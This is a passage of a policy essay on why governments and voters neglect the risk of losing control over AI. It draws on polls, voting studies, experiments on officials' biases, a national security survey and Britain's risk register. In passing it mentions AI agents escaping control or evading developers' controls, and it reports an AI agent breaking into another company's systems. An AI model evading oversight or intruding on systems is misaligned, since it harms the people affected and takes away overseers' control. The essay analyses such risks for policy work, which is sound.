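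Americans already seem willing to blame AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none. In the same poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% said they should not. Laws that cover loss of control, such as California's SB 53, put their duties on companies. That fits the theory, but legislators had few other parties to assign them to, and the same standards could protect against misuse too.

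Having a culprit makes it easier to find a response, as well as someone to be angry with. Chin lists six measures suited to intentional AI risks, including checking who customers are, disrupting malicious use and strengthening cybersecurity. The American rules on synthetic DNA apply the first of these to DNA suppliers. For unintentional risks, Chin lists only two measures, better accountability and analysis of why incidents happened, and the second is possible only after an incident. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, because Chin also suggests measures for AI systems that act on their own, such as making their activity visible.

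Gradual disempowerment has no culprit. Nearly everyone would take part, which makes it hard to be angry with anyone in particular. In a 2013 column carried by Claims Journal, Sunstein wrote that with climate change, the people who are the solution may also seem to be the problem. Gradual disempowerment lacks all four of Gilbert's features, so his theory predicts the weakest response to it. The response could be weaker still if Viscusi's point about disaster victims applies and people feel that anyone who gave up control voluntarily has only themselves to blame.

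The closest data come from a May 2026 Elon University survey of American adults, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026). In the survey, 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were confident. Asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% agreed that it would help them find greater purpose. Among people who used AI chatbots, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the chatbots for answers.

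So people can worry about a slow loss that has no culprit. But the survey mostly covered personal habits and relationships, not banks or ministries that could no longer work without AI. It also doesn't show whether people would put pressure on the government. Gilbert's theory is about what rouses people to act, and someone could be pessimistic about human independence without writing to their representative.

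### People or autonomous agents?

The Quinnipiac poll, a national survey of adults conducted with the university's schools of computing and business, also asked Americans to choose between a human culprit and an artificial one. Quinnipiac usually conducts such polls by telephone. For a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) in May, live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers and spoke in English or Spanish. These are the main results from September.

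| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Which concerns you more? | Humans using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33%, no opinion 12%, neither (volunteered) 2% |
| How important is it for the United States to establish guardrails for AI? | Very 74%, somewhat 17%, not so 3%, not at all 4% |
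| Will AI do more good or harm in your daily life? | More harm 53%, more good 34%, no opinion 13% |

Thirty percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In further results reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% thought the opposite.

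73% were very or somewhat concerned about human survival, and 52% worried more about people than about autonomous agents. The two figures add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of Americans held both views. These views are compatible because the question about survival didn't specify how AI might threaten it. Someone who feared that people would use AI to design a virus, for example, could have given both answers.

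People's greater worry about human culprits fits the theory, particularly because the poll came soon after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. If people had named the danger most recently in the news, more might have chosen the agents. The poll counted how many people worried more about each danger, not how much more they worried. It therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion of Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm.

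Respondents may also have thought misuse more likely because criminals already use AI, in which case intention may not have affected their answers. Harm by people using AI is also a broad category that could include fraud, surveillance, war and biological weapons, so someone who cared only about expected harm could reasonably choose it.

Both answers also included a culprit. "Autonomous AI agents" sounds like something that acts by itself, and the 33% who chose it may have been picturing a machine villain. The question therefore compared human and artificial agents and left out gradual disempowerment, the danger for which the theory makes its clearest prediction.

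An experiment could separate the effect of intention from that of likelihood. Researchers could tell everyone that a power grid failure had a 1% chance of happening next year and would kill 1,000 people, and vary only the cause: a terrorist using AI, a rogue AI system, or years of growing reliance on software that no engineer still understood. If people still wanted to spend more on stopping the terrorist, the reason couldn't be a belief that misuse is more likely.

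## What does a politician gain by preventing something that has never happened?

An official can believe in a danger, fear it and know whom to blame for it, and still have little political reason to prevent it. Prevention costs money or annoys people now. If it works, nothing happens, and voters can't tell a prevented disaster from one that was never coming. Political scientists have tested whether voters reward prevention anyway, mostly by studying floods, storms and pensions, where they can measure votes and costs.

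### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra compared votes in about 3,100 counties in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in those counties over the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as flood risk or a Republican lean, didn't affect the comparison.

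Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. That is roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending won the party no votes that they could detect, although they estimated that $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Those estimates are averages, and the next dollar might prevent less damage if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

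Federal budgets shifted toward what voters rewarded. Before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 1 cent, or 5 cents if we count fire department grants, which mostly had to do with terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters fail to reward preparedness spending because they are impatient, or because they credit a new levee to whichever president is in office when it holds. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, and spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Who received the money did matter, since voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending pays for shared needs, so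 the study can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that paid them directly.

Government spending on preparedness was also too small for many voters to notice. Excluding fire department grants, it never exceeded $1.59 per person in the three years before an election.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that votes don't reveal what people want, so they asked people directly. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention before relief, and 20% said the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents then imagined a governor running for re-election who had increased spending on either prevention or relief, and had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending won the governor 3.3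 times as much support as increasing relief spending. Real voters seem to agree, since they approved 9 of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers found for 1990 to 2022, slightly more than the usual share.

Both studies could be right. Everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, but in a real election voters hear about relief because it follows a disaster in the news. They seldom hear about a flood that a levee stopped. People may favour prevention and still not give politicians the credit they need to be re-elected.

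Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness, and they are more willing to spend on relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials who expect voters to punish them for spending on prevention are wrong, at least if both parties back the project, the money isn't wasted and someone explains what it is for.

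All of this concerns disasters that people already know about. In January 2005, California's water department warned that the levees in the Central Valley were unsafe, but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, after supporters cited Katrina in their official ballot argument. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted for it, although most of the money would be spent far away. A disaster in another state was enough of a precedent, but no state or country has yet had a catastrophic loss of control of AI.

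Personal experience seems to matter less than a famous example. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through a natural disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than those who hadn't. Support was higher among patient people and, regardless of party, among people who had read that a flood dam would be cheap or effective. Nobody can give voters comparable figures on the cost or effectiveness of measures to prevent loss of control over AI.

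### Why voters might distrust prevention

Voters could also have good reasons not to reward prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but don't know what motivates their politicians. These voters know that the government spends too little on preventing disasters, but they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more.

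A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 20% of mayors are corrupt and like expensive flood walls because their friends build them. A corrupt mayor proposes an expensive wall 90% of the time. An honest mayor does so 30% of the time, when the town needs one. Voters can't judge the engineering. When they see a proposal for an expensive wall, the probability that their mayor is corrupt rises from 20% to

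(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

A challenger has only the usual 20% chance of being corrupt, so voters have reason to prefer the challenger. Honest mayors who foresee this will propose fewer walls, leaving out some that the town needs.

Prevention is especially open to this suspicion because voters may wait decades to find out whether the wall works. But when Gilens and colleagues gave people reasons to prefer relief, people found the risk of corruption less persuasive than several of the other reasons. The model shows that rational voters could behave this way, but it doesn't show that they do.

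Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested a related doubt, that the government won't deliver what it promises, in *Does Timing Matter?* (2008). They gave 1,067 Americans a short briefing about Social Security, the state pension. It described a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid much bigger tax rises and benefit cuts later. The researchers randomly varied whether the bigger changes would otherwise come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

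Timing made a moderate difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 higher when the trouble was five years away rather than 40, about the same as the gap between people with and without a college degree. Most people opposed the plan on every question.

The difference apparently came from doubt. People who trusted the government to use money wisely cared little about the timing, while people who distrusted it cared a great deal. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) reports little evidence that people placed a low value on the future or expected to be dead by then. People thought that the plan might fail, or that later politicians would spend the savings on something else.

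The researchers' evidence on trust is only a correlation, because they couldn't assign people to trust the government. They did tell some respondents that experts thought the plan would be easy to carry out, and this made timing matter less. But in the 2008 version of the analysis, the reassurance barely changed how likely people thought the plan was to work, so it is unclear why it made timing matter less.

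If doubt is the main obstacle, an official who wants people to accept the costs of controlling AI has to convince them that the danger is real, that the rules would work, and that the next government would keep the rules.

### A disaster with a 2% chance each year

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it will happen at least once during a two-year term in the US House of Representatives is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Over 20 years, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

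Suppose also that a defence would cost $10 billion, last 20 years and completely prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. Counting only the first disaster, and ignoring interest, the defence is worth about $33 billion to the public. Over the next two years it is worth only $4 billion, less than it costs.

An official who cares only about votes would make a different comparison. Prevention pays if

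(chance of disaster while in office × blame avoided) + credit won > political cost today

Suppose the official would lose 1 percentage point of the vote by raising taxes to pay for the defence, and 10 points if the disaster struck an unprepared country. Nobody gives credit for a disaster that doesn't happen. Whether the official gains by funding the defence then depends on how long they expect to be in office.

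| Years in office | Chance of disaster | Expected blame avoided (points) | Net gain from prevention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 11% | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| 20 | 33% | 3.3 | +2.3 |

With these numbers, prevention benefits a politician once the cumulative chance of disaster reaches 10%, which takes a little over five years. A senator with a six-year term would narrowly favour the defence, while a representative would vote against it unless it won at least 0.6 points of credit.

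Credit is hard to win because 96% of two-year terms would pass without the disaster even if nobody did anything. Voters therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet term about whether their representative did a good job. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, analyse an official whose employer cannot observe the official's ability or actions and has to judge by results. If the crisis is rare enough, the official neglects prevention and works on other things, even when the crisis could be catastrophic and the employer would want it prevented.

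The table exaggerates the effect of short terms, because most politicians hope to win again. A representative with a 90% chance of winning each re-election has about a 29% chance of being in office when the disaster strikes, not far below the figure for 20 years. Officials' incentives depend on how long they expect their careers to last, although those who face a close race this year may still put off anything unpopular.

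The 10 points of blame are also doubtful when there is no precedent. Voters can ask after a flood why nobody repaired the levee, but after an unprecedented disaster an official can say that nobody saw it coming, though each public warning weakens that excuse. Human extinction would leave no voters to blame anyone, which is an extreme case of what Wiener called underdeterrence, so officials would need another reason to prevent it, such as wanting to stay alive.

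### Politicians who acted anyway

Governments do sometimes impose costs now for benefits much later. Congress raised Social Security taxes in 1977 and again in 1983, and the system built up a surplus for the retirement of people then in their twenties and thirties. This is a real exception, but in 1983 the pension fund was within months of running out of money, so Congress was preventing a disaster that was otherwise certain to happen before the next election.

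Other pension reforms fit the theory better. Jacobs and Matthews cite earlier research on Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who reduced the political risk of cutting public pensions by scheduling the deepest cuts to begin more than a decade later, when somebody else would be in office.

Climate laws have used both approaches. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which passed almost unanimously, committed the country to cutting its emissions by 80% by 2050 and left most of the difficult steps to later governments. The Conservatives, who had supported it, promised in 2025 to repeal it. The American climate law of 2022 relied on subsidies, so people and companies benefited straight away. Congress ended many of those subsidies in 2025, the kind of reversal that participants in Jacobs and Matthews's experiment worried about.

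If short terms were the main cause of neglect, unelected officials who serve for decades, such as civil servants and military officers, should be much better at prevention. There is some evidence that they are. The Pentagon already had an official who understood hacking when Reagan asked about *WarGames*, and the CDC planned for an anthrax attack three years before one happened.

But career officials depend on elected ones for money. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Agency staff told Healy and Malhotra that they thought the programme was a success. The new Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle in which it reportedly helped to limit the damage.

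Career officials respond to blame too. FEMA staff said the agency had come to focus on relief partly because critics had faulted it for failing to help victims of an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992. And an official who spends decades in government but changes posts every three years can leave a risk to a successor, just as a politician can.

### When the danger is only a few years away

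Many people who work on AI now expect systems that could escape human control within a few years, when many current officials will still be in office. Suppose a representative puts the chance of a disastrous loss of control at 10% a year. The chance over a two-year term is 19%, so the expected blame in the example above is 1.9 points, almost twice what the representative would lose by preventing the disaster. A selfish politician who believed this would act, so a short time horizon couldn't explain a decision to wait.

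The lack of precedent could explain the neglect. A representative who has heard the same forecast but finds it hard to believe might put the chance at 0.1% a year. The expected blame is then only 0.02 points, and even 20 years in office would raise it to 0.2, so longer terms would make little difference.

Bringing a danger closer may not change voters' minds much either. In the Social Security experiment, support for the plan was only moderately higher when trouble was five years away than when it was 40. AI may be an easier case, because few voters would pay directly for rules on a handful of companies. The September Quinnipiac poll found overwhelming support for making those companies meet safety standards, which suggests politicians could win some credit for doing so. But Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters may favour something in a poll and not reward the politician who does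 it.

A short deadline also rules out slow remedies. If it takes five years to negotiate a treaty or train enough inspectors, a government that expects trouble in three has less reason to start.

The electoral problem also does little to explain why governments have done more about misuse than about loss of control. Voters see neither the epidemic that DNA screening prevents nor the AI escape that a safety rule prevents. Screening rules may have been easier to adopt because many DNA suppliers wanted them, or officials may think an epidemic caused by misuse is more likely than an AI escape.

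Politicians' short time horizons better explain why they neglect gradual disempowerment. A ministry that hands work to AI saves money this year, but losing the staff who could do that work without AI may not matter until long after the minister has left. A minister who kept those staff would have to defend the expense at every budget and could never point to a moment when keeping them had prevented a problem.

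### Institutions meant to lengthen time horizons

Some governments have appointed officials to speak for people who aren't born yet. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law. The commissioner can review how public bodies plan for the long term and make recommendations, but can't overrule them. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy's within four years. There is little evidence on whether any of these offices changed major decisions.

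A commissioner can't lengthen a minister's term, but could increase the blame in the calculation above by putting a warning on record. If the disaster then happened, the minister couldn't claim that nobody had foreseen it.

*Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) offers better evidence on how to reassure voters, from three experiments on taxes. Support for raising the petrol tax to repair roads was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the money than when Congress would. People were also more willing to pay when the law reserved the revenue for one purpose in a separate fund. Putting unelected, non-partisan officials in charge of the budget did little to reassure them. An independent AI agency might make better decisions than Congress, but this result gives no reason to expect that it would make voters more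 willing to bear the costs.

Governments can also make prevention easier to see. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democrats' share of the vote was 1.9 points more favourable to them in counties with Project Impact than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so they may have differed in other ways, but Healy and Malhotra thought voters might have noticed the programme because it involved local businesses and community leaders. Every passenger sees airport security, which may be one reason politicians fund so much of it.

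Finally, legislators can agree in advance on how to respond if a danger grows. A law could, for example, require a company to stop training an AI system if tests showed that it could evade its developer's controls. Such a law is politically easy to pass while no system is close to that limit. The political difficulty comes later, when a company has a valuable product to lose and a strong reason to lobby for an exemption.

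Automatic rules outside AI have had mixed results. A 1997 American law cut the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, paid to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Congress allowed one cut, in 2002, then blocked later ones 17 times before it repealed the formula in 2015. Sweden's automatic rule reduced pensions in 2010, after the financial crisis, but parliament had first changed the formula to make the cut smaller.

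## Do officials judge risks as the public does?

Most experiments on risk perception tested students or ordinary members of the public. Officials might judge risks better because they have advisers, statistics and practice at deciding for other people, or worse if politics attracts people prone to certain mistakes. Researchers have studied this by giving officials the same decisions as everyone else.

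### Politicians

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same set of policy decisions to sitting members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They concluded that the politicians were at least as prone to common errors as the citizens.

One decision came from an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is about to strike, and the government has two possible responses. The safe one will save a third of the people at risk. The other is a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. The outcomes are the same either way, so the wording shouldn't affect anyone's choice.

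The table gives the main results from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, the article's online supplement. The framing task included 154 politicians, and each of the others included between 211 and 382.

| Task | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when they read about lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble when they read about deaths | 80% | 71% |
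| Voted to put more money into a disappointing loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Preferred whichever economic plan was described as the current one | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum that made it worth waiting two years, instead of getting $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

The wording of the choice shifted politicians' answers by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, so experience in office did not protect politicians from the effect. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) found that wording also swayed 440 local politicians in the United States. If the effect carries over to AI, a minister who hears that slowing down means losing the lead to China may be more willing to gamble than one who hears what the country would gain from caution.

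Only the loan programme produced a clear difference between politicians and citizens. Sheffer and colleagues took it as evidence that politicians are especially prone to the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing with a failing project because of what it has already cost. A reader might doubt this, because the scenario also included a forecast. The government had lent $500 million to small businesses and got back either $50 million or $200 million less than planned. The department in charge wanted another $100 million and projected that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Anyone who believed the projection had good reason to vote yes. The size of the earlier loss also made little difference to politicians, 81% of whom voted yes after the large loss and 86% after the small one. They may have trusted the department's forecast more than citizens did. If so, they could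 miss a danger that no department is responsible for forecasting.

The question about waiting helps show whether politicians are short-sighted. They chose between $10 million to build a community centre in six months and a larger guaranteed sum in two years. On average, they required $14.3 million to wait, which implies that they discounted the future by about 27% a year. At that rate, a benefit ten years away is worth only 9% of the same benefit today. The estimate is rough because the offers went up in large steps, and the analysis left out people whose answers were inconsistent (30% of the politicians and half of the citizens).

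But the politicians were no more impatient than the citizens, so if politicians neglect distant dangers more than voters would, their incentives are a more likely cause than their temperament. Sheffer and Loewen wrote in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that politicians especially favoured the quicker payoff if they were told that an election would take place during the wait. The supplement gives this little support, because mentioning an election raised the average sum only from $14.0 million to $14.65 million, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the experiment can't rule out electoral pressure, because no voter would ever learn what a politician chose in the interview.

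### Aid officials

Civil servants prepare most of the evidence that politicians see. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,053 staff of the World Bank and 825 of the Department for International Development (DFID), which then ran British overseas aid. Their version of the disease problem had 12,000 people at risk. Among staff who read about lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% of those who read about deaths. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the figures for students were 28% and 78%. The staff were therefore a little less sensitive to wording than the students, but the two versions differed slightly, and Banuri and colleagues didn't test the public for comparison.

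Another experiment tested confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence in a way that supports what one already believes. Staff had to say what a small table of numbers showed. Some were told that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that the same numbers came from a study of whether raising the minimum wage helped the poor. The numbers were taken from an earlier experiment by Kahan and colleagues, and a quick glance at them would give the wrong answer. In the skin cream version, 65% of staff answered correctly, compared with 45% in the minimum wage version, which is worse than guessing.

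Bias explains only part of that 20-point gap, because the minimum wage story was also more complicated, involving a reform, local governments and movements of capital. Comparing staff with different politics gives better evidence of bias. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read the table correctly than staff with neutral views. When the data showed that it helped the poor, staff who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly. Political views made no difference to how staff read the skin cream data.

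This matters for AI because much of the evidence on loss of control comes from laboratory tests that take some effort to interpret. Officials who think the danger is hype could misread a table of test results, and so could those who expect a catastrophe. Discussion may help. In a follow-up described in a World Bank brief, a small group of DFID staff answered alone and then again after talking in pairs. Their accuracy on the confirmation bias task improved by 12%, and a sunk-cost bias disappeared. The wording of the disease problem still affected their answers about as much as before.

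### Experiments on both groups

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) is a meta-analysis of experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. It covered 162 effects from 26 studies. The elites reacted differently from the public in 39 cases (24%). With so many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance, and 19 (12%) remained after Kertzer corrected for this.

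That may be weaker evidence than it sounds that officials think like everyone else, because two groups will also look alike if an experiment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked for this in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 effects that they thought didn't belong, such as placebo tests, and found that only 28 of the remaining 139 were detectable in the public. Elites reacted differently from the public in 12 of those 28, or 43%.

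The 43% is probably too high, because selecting experiments in which the public clearly reacted favors those in which chance exaggerated the reaction. This makes elites seem more different from the public than they are. The true figure could be anywhere between the two estimates, and Guntermann and Lenz thought 28 cases were too few for a firm conclusion.

Their figures for well-known psychological biases are more useful here, because this explanation of AI policy depends on such biases. After they combined similar effects, 90 remained, of which 24 involved these biases. Before any correction for chance, elites differed from the public in 5 of those 24, compared with 27 of the other 66. Officials therefore seem to share the public's well-known biases more than its other reactions.

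Elites and the public often hold different opinions. In surveys on foreign policy since 1975, the correlation between their views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. It rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences between the groups. Many of the gaps come from who the elites are rather than from their expertise, according to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020).

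It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that officials have the same biases as the public. The assumption is safest for framing, which Sheffer and Banuri both tested on officials. Neither tested whether officials judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, or whether they act on dread. The evidence for those two claims still comes from people who are not officials.

### What national security practitioners think about AI

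*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 national security practitioners whom the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked about AI between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and senior staff of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress.

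| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to US national security | Misuse by adversaries 72%, automated disinformation 51%, weak cybersecurity in AI systems 39%, people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more; the most common answer was from 1% to under 5% |
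| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most said less than 1% |
| Speed of AI development or safety? | Balanced 38%, towards safety 32%, towards speed 29% |

The median answer to the second question was one in three. We would expect answers near zero if officials found loss of control hard to believe in because it has no precedent. Respondents gave these answers before the most serious AI incidents of the summer. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili's reminder that the survey closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

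The threat ranking fits the psychological explanation better. Misuse came well ahead, just as more Americans in the September Quinnipiac poll worried about people using AI than about autonomous agents. But 39% of respondents put the gradual loss of human agency in their top three, although the theories of imaginability and blame both predict that officials would largely overlook it. The same share chose security flaws in AI systems, which hackers can already exploit.

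A lower ranking isn't necessarily a mistake either. The question was about threats to US national security, and an adversary with a biological weapon is more clearly such a threat than a ministry that can't work without software. The misuse option was also broad, covering both biological and cyber weapons, which would help it attract votes.

### What "outside human control" might mean

The 33% figure is easy to misread because AI "operating outside human control" could mean an agent escaping a test environment for an afternoon or people permanently losing the ability to command their machines. The answers may have been so spread out partly because someone thinking of the first could reasonably answer 90%, and someone thinking of the second 2%.

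Answers to the catastrophe question suggest that most respondents were imagining a survivable loss of control. To be consistent, a respondent who put the chance of losing control within ten years at 33% and the chance of a catastrophe before 2050 at 3% must think that at most one loss of control in eleven would lead to a catastrophe by then. So the survey is good evidence that these practitioners expect a loss of control over AI systems, but much weaker evidence that they expect it to lead to disaster.

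Some of the publicity overstated the survey's results. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a median answer of 33%. The report also highlights that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That percentage includes only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents less than a third of the sample, or about 34 people. Nine of them put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it.

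### Who answered the survey

IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that such a sample probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important issue. That seems right, since 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy and 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. A typical member of Congress or deputy secretary spends most of the week on other things. Weber's account of climate scientists implies that people who work closely with a danger worry about it more, so the median for officials in general could be much lower than 33%.

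The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the survey and was a partner in it. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and an advocate of caution might not want some of the results. For example, most respondents put the chance of extinction below 1%. FLI's interests could still have influenced which questions IST asked and who was willing to answer them. All respondents also saw the options in the same order, which may have led more of them to choose options near the top of each list.

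Even with these limits, the survey helps to separate the three meanings of neglect. It gives little reason to think that practitioners who work on AI disbelieve in loss of control, and some evidence that they rank it below misuse. Its evidence on action consists only of respondents' opinions about their own institutions, but those opinions were critical. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% chose laws and regulations. In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe the distance between judgement and action as the finding that underlies all the others.

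### Local officials and foreign-policy experts

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed less specialized officials, local policymakers across the United States, in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), they report that the officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and that many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most supported government oversight, and support among Republicans grew from a minority to a majority between the two surveys.

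These results are dated, because both waves came long before AI agents did much work without supervision. But they show that officials' views can change within a year without a disaster. The launch of ChatGPT gave local officials direct experience of AI without any loss of control.

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported foreign-policy experts' expectations for 2035. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. More than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. The experts seem to believe that governments respond more readily to events than to forecasts, but their opinion doesn't show that an accident would prompt change, or that nothing else could.

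### Neglect without a biased official

The way a government sorts and scores risks can lead it to neglect a danger, even if every official believes the danger is real and judges it sensibly.

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment that ministries use to plan for emergencies. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely variations. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. In the 2023 edition, they estimated the likelihood of attacks over the next two years and of accidents and natural hazards over the next five. A likelihood below 0.2% scored 1, and one above 25% scored 5.

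Suppose officials agree that AI can't escape human control in the next five years, because the systems won't be capable enough, but that it has an 8% chance of doing so in each of the five years after that. The chance over ten years is then 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%, close to the median answer in the IST survey. Their score would depend entirely on the period the form covers, since the chance over the first five years is zero.

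| Period | Chance of losing control | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Next 2 years | 0% | 1 |
| Next 5 years | 0% | 1 |
| Next 10 years | 34% | 5 |

The officials made no error of judgement and filled in the form correctly, but a danger they consider quite likely still ended up at the bottom of the scale. If preparing for it takes more than five years, they will start too late.

The impact scores have a similar problem. The top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a flood that killed 1,100 people and a catastrophe that killed everyone in Britain would both get a 5. Like people's concern in the experiments on saving lives, the register's scores do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, whatever the officials who complete it feel.

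There are good reasons for these rules. The register exists mainly to help emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds or pumps they will soon need. Estimates for ten years ahead are also much less reliable, and a register full of speculative catastrophes would not be much use to a county council.

A House of Lords committee nevertheless thought the balance was wrong. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), it criticized the government for looking only two years ahead and for giving too little attention to unlikely but very severe risks. The government later extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but that would still be too short in the example above.

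AI does appear in the 2023 register, but without a score. Officials listed it among "chronic" risks, which do their damage over a long time, and gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks to a separate publication. The register's existing entries for biological attacks and cyberattacks would cover attacks of those kinds that used AI, and each entry has a department in charge of it. Loss of control over AI has no entry of its own, so no department has to write a scenario for it or explain what it has done to prepare.

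The United States has tried to look much further ahead with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 and requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Congress required the assessment to cover dangers including nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The RAND Corporation carried out the assessment and published it in 2024. Its chapter on AI treated the technology largely as something that could make other catastrophes worse, for example by contributing to a nuclear war or a pandemic.

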